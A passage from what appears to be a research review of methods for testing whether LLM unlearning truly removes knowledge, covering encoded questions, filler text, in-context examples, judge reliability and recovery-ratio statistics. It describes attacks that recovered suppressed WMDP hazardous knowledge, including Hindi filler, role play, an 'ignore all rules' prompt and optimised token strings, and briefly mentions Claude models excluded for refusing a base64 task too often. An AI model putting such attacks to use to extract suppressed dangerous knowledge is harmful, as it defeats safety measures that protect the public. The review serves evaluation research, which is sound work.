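*Base64Bench* also excluded several Claude models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, because they refused the task or triggered output filters too often. The strings were made to look somewhat like passwords and keys, which may explain the refusals. Plain questions should cause fewer of these problems, but a model that doesn't answer an encoded question may be refusing to handle the encoding even though it could decode it.

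All these benchmarks require the model to write out the decoded text, so they provide less evidence about whether it can decode silently. *LLMs Understand Base64* (2024), a blog post with a few demonstrations, reports that chat models respond to instructions written in base64 instead of just converting them. This is some evidence that models can read base64 without writing out a translation, but the examples are too few to estimate accuracy. None of the benchmarks covers leetspeak.

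### A random substitution cipher without the key

*RASHID* (Bafna, Shim and colleagues, 2026) studies how models learn a language from the prompt alone, using artificial languages made by shuffling the letters of real ones. This required a cipher that models cannot read, because the experiment would have been worthless if they had undone the shuffling.

Bafna and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.1 on 150 enciphered texts in Hindi, French, Turkish, Telugu and Polish. Their instructions led the model step by step through guessing the language, working out the type of cipher, recovering the original text and translating it into English. They did not give it the substitution table or the name of the language. In every language, the recovered texts scored below 5 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for how many words and phrases a text shares with the correct version. Bafna and colleagues describe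 this as close to random. GPT-5.1 consistently mistook the Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French texts for English. It often recognised the Polish texts but could not decipher them either.

The English translations were better when the prompt also contained word meanings and sample translations, but only about as good as when the model wasn't asked to decipher anything. The model seems to have relied on the supplied words without solving the cipher. The paper uses two small open models elsewhere, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but this test used only GPT-5.1.

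The result concerns codebreaking, where the model has to work out the substitution table itself, and the texts were short for that purpose. Bafna and colleagues accept that a model might succeed with more text, more specific instructions or training for the task. The task is much easier if the tester supplies the table, because the model then only has to look up each letter, and GPT-5.1's failure does not show that it would fail at this. The failure does mean that a model's failure to answer a question in an unknown substitution cipher is no evidence about whether it knows the answer.

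### Why some encodings are easier than others

How often an encoding occurs in training data explains much of the pattern. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ciphers that shift the alphabet by different amounts. Both models did significantly better with a shift of thirteen than with a shift of two, although a shift of two is less work for a person counting along the alphabet. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains that these ciphers appear in training data because internet forums use ROT13, the shift of thirteen, to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions, and codebreaking tutorials use shifts of one and three. *LLMs Understand Base64* similarly explains that many web pages contain base64, so learning it helps a model predict web text.

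Caesar and Atbash allow a fairly clean comparison because both replace each letter with a fixed other letter and make a text about 2.4 to 2.5 times as long in tokens. GPT-4o decoded 90% of the Caesar texts and 17% of the Atbash texts. Maskey and colleagues attribute the difference to Caesar appearing more often in training data, and conclude that models can decode only methods they have seen there.

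Claude 3.5 Sonnet can evidently pick up some new ciphers from a few examples, so that conclusion is too strong. In *CipherBank*, it decoded 58% of texts in ParityShift, a cipher designed for the benchmark, after seeing three examples. It decoded only 39% in another of the benchmark's own ciphers and 5% in a third, so it does not pick up every new rule. Training frequency seems to matter most for models that are weak at following an unfamiliar rule.

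Decoding accuracy depends on the encoded text as well as the encoding. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), a follow-up to the work by McCoy and colleagues, compared six models, including o1, on shift ciphers and three other tasks. All six were more accurate when the correct output was likely text. In the tests by Maskey and colleagues, Shakespearean texts lowered GPT-4o's share of exact answers by 16 percentage points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 9. Accuracy measured on everyday sentences will therefore somewhat overestimate accuracy on questions full of rare names. For an unlearning test, it would be better to measure decoding accuracy on harmless questions with similarly rare names.

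The effect of **tokenization** is less clear. Maskey and colleagues counted tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer and found that Bacon's cipher makes a text 7.93 times as long. They give this as one reason why every model failed on the cipher, along with its rarity. But Morse code makes a text 6.90 times as long, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 95% of the Morse texts. Rail Fence makes a text only 2.28 times as long, yet no model decoded more than about 1% of its texts exactly. Long token sequences probably make an unfamiliar cipher harder to learn from a few examples, but they are not much of an obstacle when the model already knows the code.

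Longer texts offer more chances for error. When Maskey and colleagues compared texts of up to 100 characters with texts of about 300, the share of exact answers fell by 19 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, ten for GPT-4o and one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best decoder. These drops are much smaller than independent errors would produce. Forget questions tend to be short, so length should rarely stop a strong model.

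Reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length in writing before they answer, can apply a rule letter by letter even if they have rarely seen that rule. This helps most with the rarer ciphers. On Atbash, o4-mini scored 88% and GPT-4o scored 17%. In *CipherBank*, DeepSeek-R1 scored 59% on Atbash, compared with 15% for the chat model DeepSeek-V3, and o1 scored higher on Atbash (79%) than on the more common ROT13 (60%).

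But written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for decoding. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model, had the best average over all nine ciphers in *CipherBank*, at 45% against o1's 41%. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, averaged below 1%. On texts written backwards, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 11% right, while the chat model DeepSeek-V3 got 28%. Output limits may also have lowered some scores. Maskey and colleagues capped outputs at 1,536 tokens, and an average text in Bacon's cipher takes up about 760 tokens before any working. If the cap included o4-mini's reasoning, the model's score of zero on that cipher may be partly due to a lack of space.

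### What this means for an unlearned model

Suppose an unlearning method only adds a filter on plain words, and the model would recall 80% of the facts without it. A tester encodes the questions in base64 and accepts plain answers. If the model decodes 2% of the questions, it will answer 0.02 × 0.8, or 1.6%, correctly, and the unlearning will look excellent. If a stronger model with the same filter and recall decodes 90%, it will answer 72% correctly, although the unlearning is equally poor in both models.

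The small models used in unlearning research can probably read very little encoded text. Zephyr-7B, in which Dang and colleagues found accidental triggers, has about as many parameters as Mistral 7B, which decoded at most 3% of the texts in any of the nine ciphers. Llama 3.1 8B could handle little base64 beyond common words. If such a model reveals nothing when questioned in base64, this is probably because it cannot read the question, and the same unlearning could fail on a stronger model that can read it.

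This is an inference from two separate bodies of work. The decoding studies tested models that had not undergone unlearning, so they did not compare one unlearning method across models with different decoding abilities. Most of the models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones can probably decode more accurately than the reported results.

However, better decoding may not always recover more unlearned knowledge. If the suppression acts on the concept, a model that decodes fluently may trigger it where a less fluent one would not, so recovery could be highest at an intermediate level of skill. If the suppression reacts only to the plain word, recovery would not decline in this way as long as the model decodes without writing the word out. The two kinds of suppression would look alike in a model too weak to read the question.

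## How can a test tell recovered knowledge from guessing, hints and failed decoding?

Suppose a tester puts 100 four-choice questions into base64 and an unlearned model gets 35 of them right. The model may have recalled some of the facts it was meant to forget, but guessing alone would get about 25 right, and examples in the prompt may have hinted at a few more answers. A score of 25 could mean that the facts are gone, or that the model might be unable to read base64. To choose between these explanations, the tester has to try the same questions on other models and also test this model on different questions.

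### Control conditions

| Control | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The base model answers the same encoded questions | The score to expect if unlearning had changed nothing |
| The unlearned model answers retain questions in the same encoding | General damage, including damage to its handling of the encoding |
| Both models turn harmless encoded text back into plain English | Decoding accuracy, with no facts to recall |
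| A retrained model answers the same encoded questions | The score a model can reach without the knowledge |

If there is no retrained model, chance level has to stand in for the last row.

Without retain questions, a tester can mistake a general improvement for recovered knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports such an improvement after further training, using control questions on both neighbouring and general subjects. The training raised the forget score of a Zephyr-7B model, previously unlearned with gradient ascent, by 16.5 percentage points. But its accuracy on general questions rose much more, from 26.3% to 54.5%, because the training partly repaired a model that the unlearning had badly damaged.

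Encoding a question doesn't change any weights, so it can't repair a model in this way, but it might bypass the damage. If an unlearned model produces gibberish for most plain questions but not for base64 ones, base64 will raise its scores on both retain and forget questions, so the rise on forget questions will not be specific to the forgotten facts.

### The recovery ratio

The base model usually does worse on encoded questions than on plain ones, so the unlearned model's raw scores on the two forms are not comparable. A recovery ratio corrects for this:

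Recovery ratio = (unlearned − chance) / (base − chance)

The ratio is 0 if the unlearned model does no better than chance and 1 if it does as well as the base model. The tester calculates it separately for each form, using the base model's score on that same form. Here is an example with invented scores:

| Form | Base model | Unlearned model | Chance | Recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 65% | 30% | 25% | 5/40 = 0.125 |
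| Base64 | 45% | 35% | 25% | 10/20 = 0.5 |

The unlearned model's raw score is only five points higher in base64 than in plain text, but the base model's score is 20 points lower. The unlearned model therefore retains half of what the base model can show in base64, compared with an eighth in plain text.

The ratio works because the difficulty of decoding largely cancels out. If a model decodes a share d of the questions, recalls the answer to a share r of those and guesses the rest, its score exceeds chance by dr × (1 − chance). Dividing the unlearned model's excess by the base model's gives:

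Recovery ratio = (d of unlearned / d of base) × (r of unlearned / r of base)

If unlearning has not affected decoding, the first fraction is 1 and the ratio is the share of recall that survives. The transcription task checks whether decoding has been affected. If the base model correctly transcribes 80% of harmless texts and the unlearned model only 60%, the first fraction is 0.75. A recovery ratio of 0.5 then means that about two thirds of the base model's recall has survived, since 0.5/0.75 is 0.67. Encoded retain questions are a second check, because their ratio should also be near 0.75 if the model has lost only decoding ability.

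With only 100 questions, these ratios are imprecise. Each raw score has a standard error of nearly five percentage points. If the errors are independent, the plain ratio of 0.125 has a standard error of 0.12, and the base64 ratio of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.27. The difference between them, 0.375, has a standard error of 0.29, so the fourfold rise could easily be due to chance. The same difference would reach two standard errors with about 240 questions. Asking both models the same questions usually makes the comparison more precise, since they tend to miss the same ones. The tester can account for this overlap by resampling the questions many times and recalculating both ratios each time.

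The ratio becomes useless when the base model can barely read the encoding. If the base model scores 28% on 100 four-choice questions and the unlearned model scores 27%, the ratio is 0.67, and one more correct answer from the unlearned model raises it to 1. With that many questions, a score of 28% is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. It would be sensible for the tester to set a minimum score for the base model before the test, such as three standard errors above chance, which is 38% here. If the base model scores below the minimum, the tester should report that it cannot read the questions and leave out the ratio.

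### Where to set the floor

Chance is a good floor only if a model without the knowledge would guess evenly. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested a Zephyr-7B model unlearned with NPO on the biology questions in WMDP, and it scored a near-chance 26%. When they added a fifth option for not knowing the answer, the model chose it more than 90% of the time. A model trained away from giving any answer can therefore score about the same as an ignorant model that guesses.

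On TOFU, the floor for open questions is well above zero, even though they offer no answer choices to guess from. Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled answers to its questions about 20 forgotten authors and used a separate model to check whether each answer implied the correct one. The retrained model had never seen these authors, yet 16.9% of its answers passed, compared with 28.8% for the base model and 20.6% for the NPO model. The NPO model's recovery ratio is 0.31 with the retrained model's pass rate as the floor, but would be 0.72 with a floor of zero.

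A model can answer some TOFU questions correctly by guessing, partly because many need only a yes or a no, as Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unlearning That Lasts*. They wrote 100 forget questions about five historical events, including the Challenger disaster, whose answers are specific dates, names or places. Zero is a more reasonable estimate of the score from guessing on these questions, though a tester could check it by adding questions about events too recent for the model to know.

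Researchers have also used a retrained model as the floor for image generators. *UNO* (2025) gave unlearned generators and a retrained one the same short course of further training on 20 examples, then measured how often each produced the forgotten kind of image. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, all the unlearned generators regained more than the retrained one. Each figure comes from a single run, but the retrained generator is the right comparison because even a generator that never had the knowledge learns something from 20 examples.

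### When the prompt supplies the answer

A prompt can contain the information that it seems to draw out of the model. Feng and colleagues raise this objection to attacks in which a computer searches for a string of tokens to place before each question. In one such attack, by Łucki and colleagues, a string of 100 tokens raised an unlearned model to nearly 55% on about 1,300 biology questions from WMDP. The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so the string can hold:

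100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

Picking one of four options takes two bits. The correct answers therefore amount to:

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

The string is long enough to hold all the answers it appears to recover. It would need to hold only 40% of the test's answers, or about 1,040 bits, because a model that knows that many and guesses the rest can score 55%.

This calculation shows only what the string could hold. The search used fewer than ten questions, so it had no access to most of the answers. To show that injection can happen, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then searched for a string using that model and seven of the questions. When they gave the string to the same model without the extra training, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They took this as evidence that information had passed through the prompt.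 The string may also have helped a weak model use knowledge it already had. They could have tested this with a string tuned on unrelated questions.

*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) shows more clearly that an attack can supply the information it appears to recover. A soft token is a list of numbers that an attacker can adjust freely and feed directly into a model in place of a word. A single soft token made a model output 150 random characters. The model could not have learned those characters in training, so they must have come from the soft token. The attack also drew the "unlearned" information out of every model tested, whether or not it had undergone unlearning, so its success was not evidence of what any of them knew.

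This objection does not apply to a cipher fixed in advance. ROT13 does not depend on the answer, so the encoded question contains no more information about it than the plain one. The same is true of a random substitution table printed in the prompt, since none of its about 88 bits (log₂ 26!) concern the Challenger. If an unlearned model gives the right answer in ROT13 but not in plain text, the difference must come from its weights or from luck.

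The choice of encoding can still reveal information about the answer. Suppose a tester who knows the answers tries eight encodings on every question and keeps whichever gives a correct response. Choosing among eight encodings conveys up to three bits per question, more than the two bits needed to specify the answer to a four-choice question. The model's correct responses then depend partly on the tester's knowledge.

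Worked examples are a more common risk, since many models need a few to follow a cipher. An example about the Challenger might include a related fact or show what sort of answer tends to be right. Feng and colleagues found such an effect in Phi-1.5, a small model that predates TOFU. When they trained it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors, its accuracy rose on questions about other authors. Since the authors are unrelated, the model must have picked up patterns in how the questions were written. A few examples in a prompt should have a weaker effect than training on hundreds, but it is safest to take them from an unrelated subject, such as cookery. The plain questions should come with the same examples in plain text, so that the two forms differ only in the encoding.

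Feng and colleagues recommend that testers set and disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add. A single fixed cipher with unrelated examples would need a budget close to zero, which is an advantage over attacks that search for a prompt.

### What attack success rates leave out

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested how easily prompting could recover facts about two TOFU authors. They applied four unlearning methods to a three-billion-parameter Llama model. A second model turned each of 40 forget questions into eight styles of prompt, including role play, false claims of authority and sentences to complete, and rewrote the prompts that failed. None of the styles used a cipher or other encoding. A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and Gupta and colleagues counted scores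 above 0.2 as successes.

The attacks succeeded in 72.8% of cases against NPO and 84.3% against RMU, with the other two methods in between. The success rate against the base model was 87.5%, not 100%, so NPO lowered it by only 14.7 percentage points and RMU by 3.2.

The table of attack results includes no retrained model, so the floor is missing. With a floor of zero, the recovery ratios are 0.83 for NPO and 0.96 for RMU. If a retrained model had scored 70% under the same attacks, the ratios would be 0.16 for NPO and 0.82 for RMU. RMU does badly either way, but the verdict on NPO depends on the retrained model's score, which nobody measured.

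There are reasons to think this number would be well above zero. The leading example of a leak is that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from his name. Another model correctly answered that he had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize, which is much harder to guess. The judge also counted some wrong answers as leaks. The author's parents are a florist and a game developer, but the judge gave 0.739 to an unlearned model's reply that they were an architect and a journalist. A retrained model would invent parents just as fluently, and the judge might count those answers as leaks too.

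One of the researchers found that error while checking ten replies by hand, without seeing the judge's scores. The researcher and the judge agreed on seven. Of the other three, the judge had accepted two wrong answers and scored one full disclosure at 0.190, just under the threshold. Ten replies chosen to cover a range of cases are too few to estimate an error rate.

Gupta and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.924, over 1,280 replies, between the judge's scores and ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order. This is weak support for the judge, because ROUGE-L can also reward a wrong answer for having the same sentence shape as the right one, and a judge with that fault would correlate well with it. In an example from Singh and colleagues, "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83 against the correct sentence, while "Paris is the capital of France"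 scores 0.5.

Singh and colleagues used a different judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had six people review its verdicts on 360 replies. They report close agreement between the judge and the reviewers, who were unanimous on 96.7% of the replies. The reviewers saw each verdict before giving their own, which may have increased agreement.

The base model also needs a separate score for each prompt style. Gupta and colleagues give only its average over the eight styles. Attacks on the NPO model succeeded 47.5% of the time with multiple-choice prompts and 87.5% with fake system instructions, but the base model may also have done worse on multiple choice.

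The same gap affects their results for translated questions, which are closer to an encoding. They translated the 40 questions into seven languages, and only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) shared enough words with the true answer to count as leaks. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The results include no base-model score for the translated questions, so unlearning may carry over well to those last three languages, or a model of this size may have failed the questions even before unlearning.

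### Many tries at the same question

Some researchers count a fact as forgotten only when every attempt to draw it out fails. Singh and colleagues call this worst-case evaluation. They ask each question in 15 wordings, then ask all 15 again after three unrelated questions with their answers. These examples encourage the model to reply in the same way.

This stricter scoring raised the forget score of a model unlearned with RMU by 43 percentage points, but it also raised the original model's score by 31 points, to 76%. Much of the RMU model's increase could come from the additional tries, which help any model that has some of the knowledge. Without the original model's score for comparison, the whole increase would look like a failure of unlearning.

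More tries also mean more lucky guesses. A model that answers yes or no at random has a more than 99.99% chance of being right at least once in 15 tries. For a four-choice question asked in ten encodings, the chance is 94%. These figures are too high for real models, because their guesses aren't independent. A model that wrongly answers "71 seconds" once will tend to repeat it. The size of this overestimate is hard to calculate, so the control model needs the same number of tries.

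Repeated sampling raises the same problem with a single wording. A model's replies usually involve some randomness, and an answer that is never its most probable reply may still turn up occasionally. Reisizadeh and colleagues define leak@k as the expected score of the most revealing of k replies to the same question. If each reply independently reveals the answer with probability p, this is:

leak@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

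At p = 2%, it comes to 2% for one reply and 92% for 128. To estimate it without depending on one lucky batch, they draw n = 200 replies per question and count the number c that reveal the answer. They then calculate the share of all possible groups of k replies that contain at least one of those c:

Estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. Averaged over the TOFU questions, with the sampling at its most random, the results were:

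| Model | 1 reply | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| Retrained model | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% |

Leakage rises by 54 percentage points for the NPO model, but it also rises by 45 points for the retrained model, which doesn't have the forgotten knowledge. With the retrained model as the floor, the NPO model's recovery ratio rises from 0.31 to 0.47, so the additional replies do bring out more of the forgotten facts, though far fewer than one would infer from the raw figures. BLUR-NPO stays below the retrained model throughout, so its score of 55.2% is not evidence of leakage.

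One of their examples, from a set of news articles, shows how a model without the knowledge can still give the correct answer. The question asks for the new number of the 666 bus to Hel, a town in Poland. In the most revealing of 64 replies, the retrained model gave the correct number, 669. A model that has only the old number could plausibly produce one close to it.

Matching the number of tries is harder when an attack revises its prompts after they fail. *REBEL* (2026), the method that Gupta and colleagues adapted, rewrites a failed prompt for up to five rounds. Giving a retrained model the final prompts from an attack on the unlearned model would be unfair, because they are the ones that happened to work on the unlearned model. The retrained model needs its own attack, with the same number of rounds.

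For ciphers, a tester can avoid most of this trouble by splitting the questions into two groups. The tester tries every encoding on the first group, picks the one with the highest recovery ratio, and then asks each question in the second group once, using only that encoding.

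## What have tests with altered and encoded characters found?

No published experiment appears to have put questions in base64, ROT13 or any other substitution cipher to an unlearned model, so there is no direct evidence on whether these encodings recover forgotten knowledge. The closest test is by Peleg and colleagues, who included leetspeak among ten altered forms of their questions. Other experiments keep the characters unchanged and vary the wording of a question or the text around it. They are still relevant because they also make the input differ from the text used for unlearning.

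### Leetspeak and random capitals

Peleg and colleagues wrote 25 facts for each of four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. They made three open models (Llama-3.2-3B, Ministral-3-3B and Qwen3.5-9B) unlearn all four topics, either one after another or all at once. With 100 facts, each percentage point in the results is one fact.

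For each fact they started from a direct question, such as "Who was the pilot of the Challenger on its final flight in 1986?", and altered it in ten ways:

- Leetspeak and random capitals within words change the characters.
- "Scrambling" shuffles the order of the words but leaves each word intact.
- Two versions translate the question into French and Spanish.
- The other five stay in plain English. They add a distracting preamble, a remark about a common misconception, a command-like prefix or a role for the model to play, or turn the question into a riddle.

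The leetspeak is mild. The example given is "Wh0 w4s th3 p1lot of th3 Ch4llenger on 1ts f1nal f1ght 1n 1986?" It changes one character in most words, leaves both e's in "Challenger" and drops the l from "flight", so it isn't strictly reversible.

Peleg and colleagues counted a fact as known if any of the ten versions got the model to reveal it, and they report only this combined score. The table shows how many of the 100 facts the Llama model revealed after unlearning all four topics at once. "All plain questions" covers direct, indirect and reverse questions.

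| Unlearning method | Direct questions | Altered questions | All plain questions | All plain and altered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71 | 64 | 95 | 96 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 8 | 4 | 38 | 38 |
| JensUn | 0 | 7 | 8 | 13 |
| NPO | 2 | 8 | 35 | 38 |
| PDU | 17 | 16 | 62 | 63 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

JensUn, from Singh and colleagues, trains the model to reply "No idea". Peleg and colleagues refined it into JensUn++. PDU treats forgetting as a constrained optimisation problem.

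Peleg and colleagues measure the effect of altering the questions by the difference between the last two columns, and report a minor increase of 0 to 2 points. That range is correct for models that unlearned one topic after another, such as JensUn on Llama, which went from 14% to 16%. But the increase reached five points for models that unlearned all the topics at once.

The increase leaves out every fact that a plain question had already revealed, so it understates how many facts the altered questions drew out. When Qwen unlearned one topic after another by gradient ascent, the altered questions drew out 19 facts, but plain questions had already revealed 18 of them, so the increase was one point. For JensUn on Llama, the table shows that the altered questions drew out seven facts, five of which plain questions had not revealed.

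It is fairer to compare the altered questions with the direct questions they were rewritten from. Five methods, three models and two ways of ordering the topics give 30 unlearned models. The altered questions revealed more facts than the direct ones in 16 of these models, the same number in nine and fewer in five. In all three base models, the altered questions revealed four to seven fewer facts. The base models had more chances to reveal each fact when asked directly, because each fact had at least 15 direct wordings but only ten altered versions.

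The alterations made the questions somewhat harder for the base models but drew slightly more facts from the unlearned ones. This would be expected if unlearning worked a little less well on altered text. The effect is small, averaging one more fact than with the direct questions. The largest increase, seven facts for JensUn on Llama, is smaller than the largest decrease, nine facts for NPO on Ministral. It is also unclear whether those seven facts came from leetspeak, French or a riddle.

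Leetspeak cannot have revealed more facts than all ten alterations together, so the combined score sets an upper limit for it. For models unlearned with JensUn++, that limit is between zero and four facts out of 100. Leetspeak and random capitals change the spelling of most words in a question. If unlearning had only filtered ordinary spellings, the altered questions should have revealed many more facts, provided that the models could read them.

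It is uncertain whether they could. The 64 facts that the base Llama model revealed might have come mostly from the French, Spanish and role-play versions. Peleg and colleagues also limited replies to 50 tokens and ran Qwen with its reasoning mode off. This left the models little room to write the question out in normal spelling first, so they mostly had to decode it internally.

Because the data set is public, someone could easily fill this gap by scoring the base and unlearned models on the leetspeak questions alone. They could also measure how often the replies are gibberish. After Llama had unlearned one topic after another by gradient ascent, 84% of its replies to forget questions were gibberish, compared with 0.4% for the base model. If leetspeak bypasses the suppression, gibberish should be less common, even among replies that get the fact wrong.

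Peleg and colleagues ran this test only on their five best methods, which did not include RMU. Random capitals would have been an obvious way to probe RMU, whose gibberish depended on the capital C in "Challenger". All the models had trained on an unusually broad forget set, with direct and reverse questions in many wordings. Models that unlearn from narrower data, as most do, might leak more under the same alterations.

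Even a clear null result for leetspeak would be weak evidence that base64 or ciphers also have no effect. Most of the letters in the leetspeak questions are unchanged, so a model that can read them probably recognises the topic early enough to trigger suppression. It may not recognise the topic that early in a harder encoding.

### Filler text before a plain question

The largest recovery in these experiments came from a prompt that left the question unchanged. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight unlearning methods on the biology questions in WMDP. They translated the questions, rewrote them as poems and conversations, and simplified their technical terms. They also tried putting irrelevant text before the questions, including several paragraphs of Hindi placeholder text.

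The Hindi filler greatly raised the accuracy of models unlearned with ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), which lowers the probability of words that a model associates with expertise in the topic. An ELM version of Zephyr-7B answered 30.2% of the plain questions correctly and 57.3% of the same questions with the filler. The base model scored 66.5% on plain questions. With chance at 25%, the recovery ratio rises from 0.13 to 0.78, assuming that filler does not affect the base model. If filler lowers the base model's score, the true ratio with filler is higher.

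Jang and colleagues found the same pattern in three other ELM models. The scores below come from a second marking method, which counts the letter from A to D that the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so the Zephyr figure differs slightly from 57.3%.

| ELM model | No filler | English filler | Latin filler | Hindi filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 30.2% | 35.2% | 37.8% | 55.1% |
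| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 30.6% | 30.3% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.0% | 39.6% | 35.8% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.5% | 40.8% | 34.3% | 59.2% |

Rises this large on about 1,300 questions cannot be due to chance. The filler cannot have supplied the answers either, because it contains no biology and is the same for every question. The knowledge must have been in the weights, so ELM had only suppressed it.

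Filler, like an encoding, is a distribution shift, meaning a change that makes the input unlike the text a model trained on. Unlike an encoding, filler leaves the question's characters unchanged, so the model has nothing to decode and every technical term keeps its usual spelling. A filter that reacted to those terms alone would have reacted with or without the Hindi filler, so ELM's suppression must depend on more of the input than the technical terms.

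This makes it more plausible that an encoded question would also get past ELM, since encoding changes the input even more thoroughly. But the one comparable result in the experiment is evidence against it. When Jang and colleagues translated the question itself into Hindi, which replaces most of its tokens, the ELM version of Zephyr scored only 28.3%. A small model trained mainly on English may do badly on biology questions in Hindi even before unlearning, so the low score could come from a failure to understand the question rather than from ELM.

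It is also unclear why Hindi worked so much better than English or Latin. The English filler is made up of sentences about things like a cat chasing a butterfly, and the Latin is the standard placeholder text "Lorem ipsum". The Hindi is in a different script and probably takes up far more tokens, because these models' tokenizers tend to break Hindi into small pieces. Its content is also different, as it is a notice that the text is meaningless and should be replaced with real material. Jang and colleagues suggest looking into tokenization. Comparing fillers with the same number of tokens in several scripts would be a good start.

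Jang and colleagues also trained probes to pick out the correct answer from the models' activations. For the ELM model, the probes did much better with the Hindi filler added. Failed probes on plain questions, like those Li and colleagues reported for RMU, are therefore weak evidence that the knowledge was removed. But when Jang and colleagues repeated the probing for RMU with the filler, they still found nothing useful.

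### What the other methods' resistance shows

Hindi filler hardly changed the other methods' scores. RMU went from 30.7% to 30.1% on Zephyr and from 27.7% to 28.0% on Llama-3-8B. TAR, a method designed to withstand tampering with the weights, rose from 27.8% to 30.3%. Jang and colleagues conclude that RMU and TAR remove knowledge more robustly than ELM, though they note that TAR also lowers general ability.

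The possibility that matters most for encodings is that RMU may work as a filter on words in the forget texts. Adding filler is a weak test of this, because those words are still in the question and should still trigger the filter. Simplifying the technical terms is a better test, and it left RMU's score on Zephyr at 30.7%. However, the rewriting instructions cover only the question, so the answer options probably kept their technical terms. RMU also stayed between 26% and 31% on translations into 11 languages, but the base model may have struggled here too.

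RMU's replies are also hard to score. Zephyr unlearned with RMU began its reply with a valid letter on only 37% of plain questions, and otherwise gave explanations, refusals or gibberish. Of the valid replies, 39% were correct. For the others, Jang and colleagues checked which of the four letters the model gave the highest probability. That letter was correct 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, so the bad formatting was evidently not masking knowledge of the answers.

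The 39% is harder to interpret. It could mean that RMU failed to suppress some of the knowledge, or that the questions that did not make the model produce gibberish were easier or less related to the subjects of the forget texts.

A tester who uses encodings could easily mistake better formatting for recovered knowledge. If invalid replies count as wrong, the RMU model scores 14% on plain questions, well below the 25% expected by chance. An encoding that only stopped the gibberish could raise the score to 25% without the model recalling anything. Something like this happened on a small scale when Jang and colleagues translated the questions into Hindi. The share of valid replies rose to about 51%, and this score rose to between 16% and 18% in two runs. But the valid replies became less accurate, and scoring the model by its most probable answer letter showed no improvement over plain English.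 This scoring method avoids the mistake, at least for multiple-choice questions.

### Examples as context in WMDP++

WMDP++, a suite of stress tests for unlearning that extends WMDP, has no encodings either. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027), who describe it in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, put passages of text or worked questions before the test question, search automatically for token strings that force an answer, and use two attacks based on dialogue. They left out another attack because its prompts tended to give clues to the answer.

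One of their results closely resembles the effect of Hindi filler. They placed biology questions, with answers, before the test questions and measured the ELM version of Zephyr again:

| Questions placed first | ELM model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 65.9% |
| School and college biology | 55.8% | 63.6% |
| Harmless expert-level biology | 47.1% | 64.2% |
| Other questions from WMDP | 39.7% | 65.0% |

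The base model answered under the same conditions, so these recovery ratios don't depend on an assumption about how the examples affect the base model. The ratio is 0.04 without examples and 0.80 with examples from school and college biology.

The examples closest to the forgotten subject helped least, which suggests that the examples did not work by supplying relevant knowledge. ELM's suppression seems to respond to the subject of the whole prompt, so adding ordinary material weakens it. This would also fit the result with the Hindi filler, which has nothing to do with biology. An encoded question might have a similar effect if the encoding keeps the model from recognising the subject.

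The examples also restored harmless knowledge. On 100 expert-level biology questions that Diamant and colleagues considered safe, the ELM model scored 28%, compared with 98% for the base model. After examples of the same kind, its score rose to 93%. ELM had apparently suppressed much more knowledge than it was meant to, and the examples restored access to this knowledge too.

The effect depends on both the method and the model. The score of an ELM version of Llama-3-8B rose only from 33.2% to 39.1% with the school and college questions. Models unlearned with RMU, NPO and two other methods did not gain from any of the examples and scored between 24% and 29%.

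### An "obfuscation" test in plain words

In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) included an "obfuscation" condition when they tested a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on the cybersecurity questions in WMDP. Although the name suggests encoding, the condition leaves the characters unaltered and puts the question into a plain-English frame, "Hypothetically, if someone wanted to … how might they proceed?" The other three conditions use role play, an instruction to ignore all rules, and a short story.

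Wang and colleagues compared three unlearning methods: RMU, SSPU and steering. SSPU is their modification of RMU that chooses the direction of the push to avoid the forgotten subject. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the activations while the model is running. On the ordinary questions, the base model scored 37.6%, steering 29.9%, RMU 27.1% and SSPU 23.9%. In the four rewritten conditions, steering scored between 33% and 42%, while SSPU stayed at or below 25%.

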